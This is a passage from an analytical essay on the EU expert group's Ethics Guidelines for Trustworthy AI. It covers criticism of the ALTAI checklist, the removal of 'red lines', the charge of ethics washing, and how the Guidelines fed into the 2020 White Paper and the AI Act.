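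Radclyffe and colleagues also object that ALTAI does not account for risk. Software that allocates aircraft seats needs much less governance than software that controls the flight, but ALTAI applies the same standard to both. They add that organisations should not assess themselves. These objections are not very damaging if ALTAI is only a prompt for reflection, since a team knows how risky its own system is, but they become serious once a company shows its diagram to customers or regulators.

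The recommendations are the weakest part of the reply, because they can leave a team unsure what to do next. Gavornik and colleagues, who have guided several organisations through ALTAI, cite the advice to "Establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system" as too general to help. They use the questions to start a discussion, then list each risk with its likelihood, its impact, the people affected and a countermeasure. For a facial recognition system, one risk was that people could not avoid being identified, and one countermeasure was a separate entrance without identifying cameras. Tokas and colleagues also found the tool's advice generic, and could not see what a recommended "stop button" would mean for an online shop. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a team assessing an industrial system received lower scores on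 two requirements but no recommendations for either.

### Newer systems and missing evidence

None of these trials tested a general-purpose language model or an autonomous agent, but the Norwegian case suggests that a company would have trouble using ALTAI on a product built around another firm's language model. The platform's employees found the exercise "very little useful" for evaluating the recommender's quality, partly because the questions seemed aimed at companies that develop their own algorithms. Many questions assume knowledge of the training data and design decisions, which a company using another firm's model would often lack.

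Researchers have proposed many revisions to the checklist. Borg and colleagues wanted versions for different stages of development and different industries, and Tokas and colleagues wanted a way to record uncertainty. But the expert group's term ended in 2020, so it could not make these changes, and Tokas and colleagues were still using the original web tool in 2026.

These studies also provide no evidence that ALTAI makes systems better. Borg and colleagues planned a product for an imaginary company, Stahl and Leach collected researchers' descriptions of their own safeguards, and Tokas and colleagues compared scores and asked for feedback. None of them measured a system before and after an assessment. In the CV example, a useful study would record selection rates at several companies, have some of them complete ALTAI, and check a year later whether their rates had changed more than the others'.

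## Did the guidelines delay binding rules or prepare them?

The Guidelines probably did more to prepare binding rules than to delay them. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it said it had derived the duties for high-risk systems from the Guidelines. Their influence on the Act's prohibitions is much harder to see, because the expert group gave up its list of unacceptable uses before publishing a draft.

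### How red lines became concerns

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of Zalando initially had the job of defining red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out without exception. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that they held several workshops and settled on a number of red lines, including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring of the kind associated with China, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document, and neither it nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version.

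Pachl, the consumer representative, gave a similar account and said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so the article doesn't include the industry's account of the dispute.

Two people without company ties give a somewhat different account. Gry Hasselbalch, a member of the group and cofounder of DataEthics.eu, argued in *A human centric approach to AI* on the day of publication that people had described the clash between industry and civil society too simply, since both camps had competing interests within them. The same piece calls the negotiation a success overall. Smuha also saw disputes that cut across these camps, but gave general AI and beneficence as examples, not the red lines. Neither account contradicts Metzinger and Pachl on who wanted the term removed.

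The term disappeared earlier than the press coverage of April 2019 might suggest. In *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, the law firm Freshfields, which took part in the group's workshops, describes a leaked early version with a list of uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". When the group published its draft in December 2018, it called the list "critical concerns" and said its members could not agree how far these uses raised concerns at all. Respondents to the public consultation therefore never had an official list of prohibitions to comment on.

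The wording on citizen scoring changed again between the draft and the final text. In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence wrote that citizens should "never be subject to systematic scoring by government", a sentence the final version omits. But the draft was already inconsistent. A few pages later, the group said only that large-scale scoring of people's moral character by public authorities "endangers" their freedom and autonomy, especially when it is disproportionate or has no legitimate purpose. The final version keeps this weaker passage and extends it to private actors. So the group became more lenient towards governments and stricter towards companies, which one would not expect if industry had simply rewritten the text.

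Metzinger complained that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. That slightly overstates the case, since human dignity remained absolute, but a red line on scoring would have spared developers from deciding when a system violates human dignity.

The group still came close to endorsing a ban on autonomous weapons. In both versions of the guidelines, it supported a September 2018 European Parliament resolution calling for negotiations on a binding international ban. It kept face recognition and covert AI in the final text as concerns.

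### What happened to long-term risk

The draft had a short sub-section on longer-term concerns, with three examples: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that form their own moral judgements and act on them) and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The group explained in footnotes that conscious machines might suffer, possibly in large numbers, and that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built those values in carefully. The members thought such outcomes might be very improbable but very harmful, and recommended spending money to reduce the uncertainty.

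In the final version, the group recommends regular reassessment in a short paragraph and notes in a footnote that some members took such examples seriously while many others thought them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta's report that the section "disappeared completely" is inexact, but the group did remove its explanation of why anyone should worry. The remaining paragraph is based on the premise that AI is "still domain-specific", which is no longer true because general-purpose models now write software, prove theorems and hold conversations.

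Industry applied pressure, but so did Dignum and Floridi, who reportedly threatened to leave. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, recalls helping Metzinger late in the process with wording that the group did not use, and shares Metzinger's disappointment with the result.

### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger charged that industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time". The longer people debate principles, the longer companies can operate without new laws. Metzinger also told Klöver and Fanta that politicians sometimes keep up a theatre of ethics as a substitute for regulation. In the Tagesspiegel op-ed, Metzinger called the debates "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy".

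Yet in the same op-ed Metzinger called the Guidelines a compromise "which is nevertheless the best in the world on the subject", and praised their basis in European fundamental rights. These views are compatible, because a company that wants to postpone legislation would rather point to a respectable code than a poor one.

The group said it did not mean to replace or deter regulation, but a lobbyist could still cite the Guidelines as a reason to wait. Smuha has a better argument that they did not delay binding rules. Many EU laws already applied to AI, the Commission was reviewing several of them, and nobody had declared a pause on new ones. The Commission had also asked the same experts for advice on binding rules. In the summer of 2019, its incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within 100 days of taking office.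 Legislation was therefore on the agenda within a few months, despite any hope industry had that the Guidelines would prevent it.

Other critics mainly objected to stopping at ethics. In a legal critique of the Guidelines, Molavi (2019) argued that enforceable law with effective red lines had to come next. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* also urged the Commission to set red lines, but said the four principles should be easier to turn into law because they rest on Charter rights.

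There is evidence that the Guidelines delayed work on binding rules once. The group interrupted its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared that the Guidelines would not be ready in time, and Klöver and Fanta found that work still on hold when the Guidelines were published. They note that this suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. But the Policy and Investment Recommendations, due in May 2019, came out on 26 June, so the pause delayed them by only a few weeks. The pause may have done more harm to their content, since the members had to settle their most contentious questions in a hurry.

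### The Policy and Investment Recommendations

The second report calls for 33 actions by the EU and its member states, according to Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019). The actions focus on four areas where the group expected AI to do the most good. Wired-Gov's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019) lists these as people and society, the private sector, the public sector, and research and academia.

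Much of the report is about making Europe better at AI. The group wanted measures to attract and keep skilled people, applied research in key sectors, faster transfer of research to the market, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. It also proposed 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university. In *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics and Ignoring Opportunity*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Chivot (2019) welcomed the measures on talent, research and sandboxes, but thought the group had concentrated too much on ethics and should have proposed reforms to the General Data Protection Regulation.

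The group recommended regulating AI according to risk, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses. Smuha reports that it asked the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" in the Guidelines. It also wanted the EU to consider whether to require traceability, auditability and pre-deployment oversight for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. These measures were voluntary in the Guidelines, which the group had published less than three months earlier.

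It also recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The same experts had just published Guidelines without one. Perhaps the industry members objected to the language of red lines more than to this ban, which would have had little effect on most European companies. Or perhaps members found it easier to ask governments for a ban than to write one into a code for companies to apply to themselves. Nobody in the group has publicly explained the change in enough detail to decide between these explanations.

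The proposed ban did not satisfy the critics. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) found that much of the report merely recommended further study and that its proposed limits on emotion tracking were vague. It noted that Metzinger and Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now, who was also a member of the group, had publicly condemned the report. Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* acknowledged some progress but said the Recommendations did not do enough to enforce human rights standards. It asked for concrete policies instead of the promotion of "so-called 'trustworthy AI'".

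Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations of the EU High-Level Expert Group*, criticised the group's framing of the problem, its choice of expertise, and its failure to acknowledge the power and infrastructure behind the modern information economy. The last criticism also applies to the seven requirements, which mostly concern how an organisation builds and runs a particular system. An online platform could meet all seven for each of its systems and still control the data and computing services on which its competitors depend.

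### The 2020 White Paper

Von der Leyen took office in December 2019, and the Commission published a White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020. This was within the 100 days, but a White Paper sets out options for legislation and invites comments, so it was less than she had promised. The Commission proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI. It also reported that, according to feedback on the Guidelines, existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

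A version leaked in January had suggested a five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces, but the published one called only for a "broad European debate", according to MIT Technology Review. Veale told the magazine that the Commission often takes more extreme positions in early drafts as a tactic. If so, the Commission gave up less than the leak implies, though Veale was still disappointed.

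Two months later, Metzinger and fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh assessed the Commission's proposals in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They thought the best proposal was to check AI products before companies could sell them in Europe, and they welcomed the attention to climate change and to risks to mental health. Their main objection was that the Commission divided AI into high-risk and low-risk by sector. They argued that software moves between sectors and its risks change over time, so harmful products would reach the market because nobody had classified them as high-risk. The AI Act later addressed part of this objection by listing specific high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and letting the Commission amend the list.

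Metzinger and Coeckelbergh also complained that the White Paper did not address autonomous weapons, and asked whether the arms industry had intervened. They gave no evidence that it had, and a simpler explanation is that defence remains largely a matter for member states. Their other complaint, that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results and that members read about the White Paper in the press, is more relevant to the question of delay. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They may have been right about their own lack of influence, but if the Commission had been using the group to postpone legislation, it would have had good reason to wait for the results.

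### What reached the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Recital 27 lists the seven requirements and describes them as non-binding ethical principles that should serve as a basis for codes of conduct. Under Article 95, the EU's AI Office and the member states encourage companies to draw up such codes, which can include elements of the Guidelines. Recitals explain a law without creating duties, and the codes are voluntary, so the Act's explicit references to the Guidelines do not make them binding.

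The more important overlap is in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which set binding requirements for high-risk systems without mentioning the Guidelines. They cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for the organisations that use a system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The person overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The group's checklist had also included a question about this. Societal and environmental well-being has no equivalent on this list, and the Act leaves most of it to the voluntary codes.

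In the invented CV-ranking example, the supplier would have to examine its data for bias and design the tool so that a recruiter could override it. The Act does not specify an acceptable gap between men's and women's selection rates, so on that point these articles would help the supplier no more than ALTAI would.

The four uses that Metzinger and Bergmann wanted to rule out fared very differently:

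| Disputed use | Final Guidelines, 2019 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Critical concern, with support for Parliament's resolution | Out of scope, because the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Citizen scoring | Critical concern, for public and private actors | Banned if a score based on social behaviour or personal traits leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
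| Facial identification | Critical concern | Limited: police may not identify people live in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes |
| Covert AI | Critical concern, with a right to know | Limited: people must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, with an exception for some systems used to detect crime |

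Only scoring is subject to a ban similar to the original red line, and that ban has conditions, so an ordinary credit score, for example, remains legal. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, as Malta's data protection authority, IDPC (2025), noted.

Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also added a ban on AI "nudification" apps.

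### Influence and coincidence

There is good evidence that the Guidelines influenced the high-risk requirements. In the memorandum attached to its 2021 proposal, the Commission said that it had derived these requirements from the Guidelines, and cited the pilot of the checklist. Officials have some reason to exaggerate the usefulness of their preparatory work, but the contents match closely, and the White Paper had already identified the gaps in existing law. The Guidelines contributed more to what the rules cover than to how they are enforced. The checks before sale and the marking of approved products come from older EU product safety law.

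The evidence that the expert group influenced the prohibitions is mostly a matter of timing. The group recommended a ban on mass scoring in 2019, and the Commission proposed one in 2021. The group may well have had some influence, but Chinese citizen scoring was already a standard warning in European debates, and other organisations were also calling for some uses of AI to be banned. The Commission's proposal covered only scoring by or for public authorities. Parliament and the member states' governments extended the ban to private actors during negotiations, after the group's term had ended. The wider ban matches the wording of the Guidelines, but this does not show that the negotiators took it from there.

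The Act's rules on general-purpose models are a clearer case of coincidence. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the recitals mention loss of control and models that copy themselves. The group cut similar material from its draft in 2019. But the Commission's 2021 proposal had no such rules, and legislators added them later, as general-purpose models spread.

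No one can know whether the EU would have legislated sooner without the Guidelines. The Commission missed von der Leyen's deadline by about 13 months, but nothing in the record connects this to the expert group, and the Commission had begun the White Paper without the group's help. The 2026 amendment postponed some duties by 16 months, which the Commission justified by saying that technical standards were not ready.
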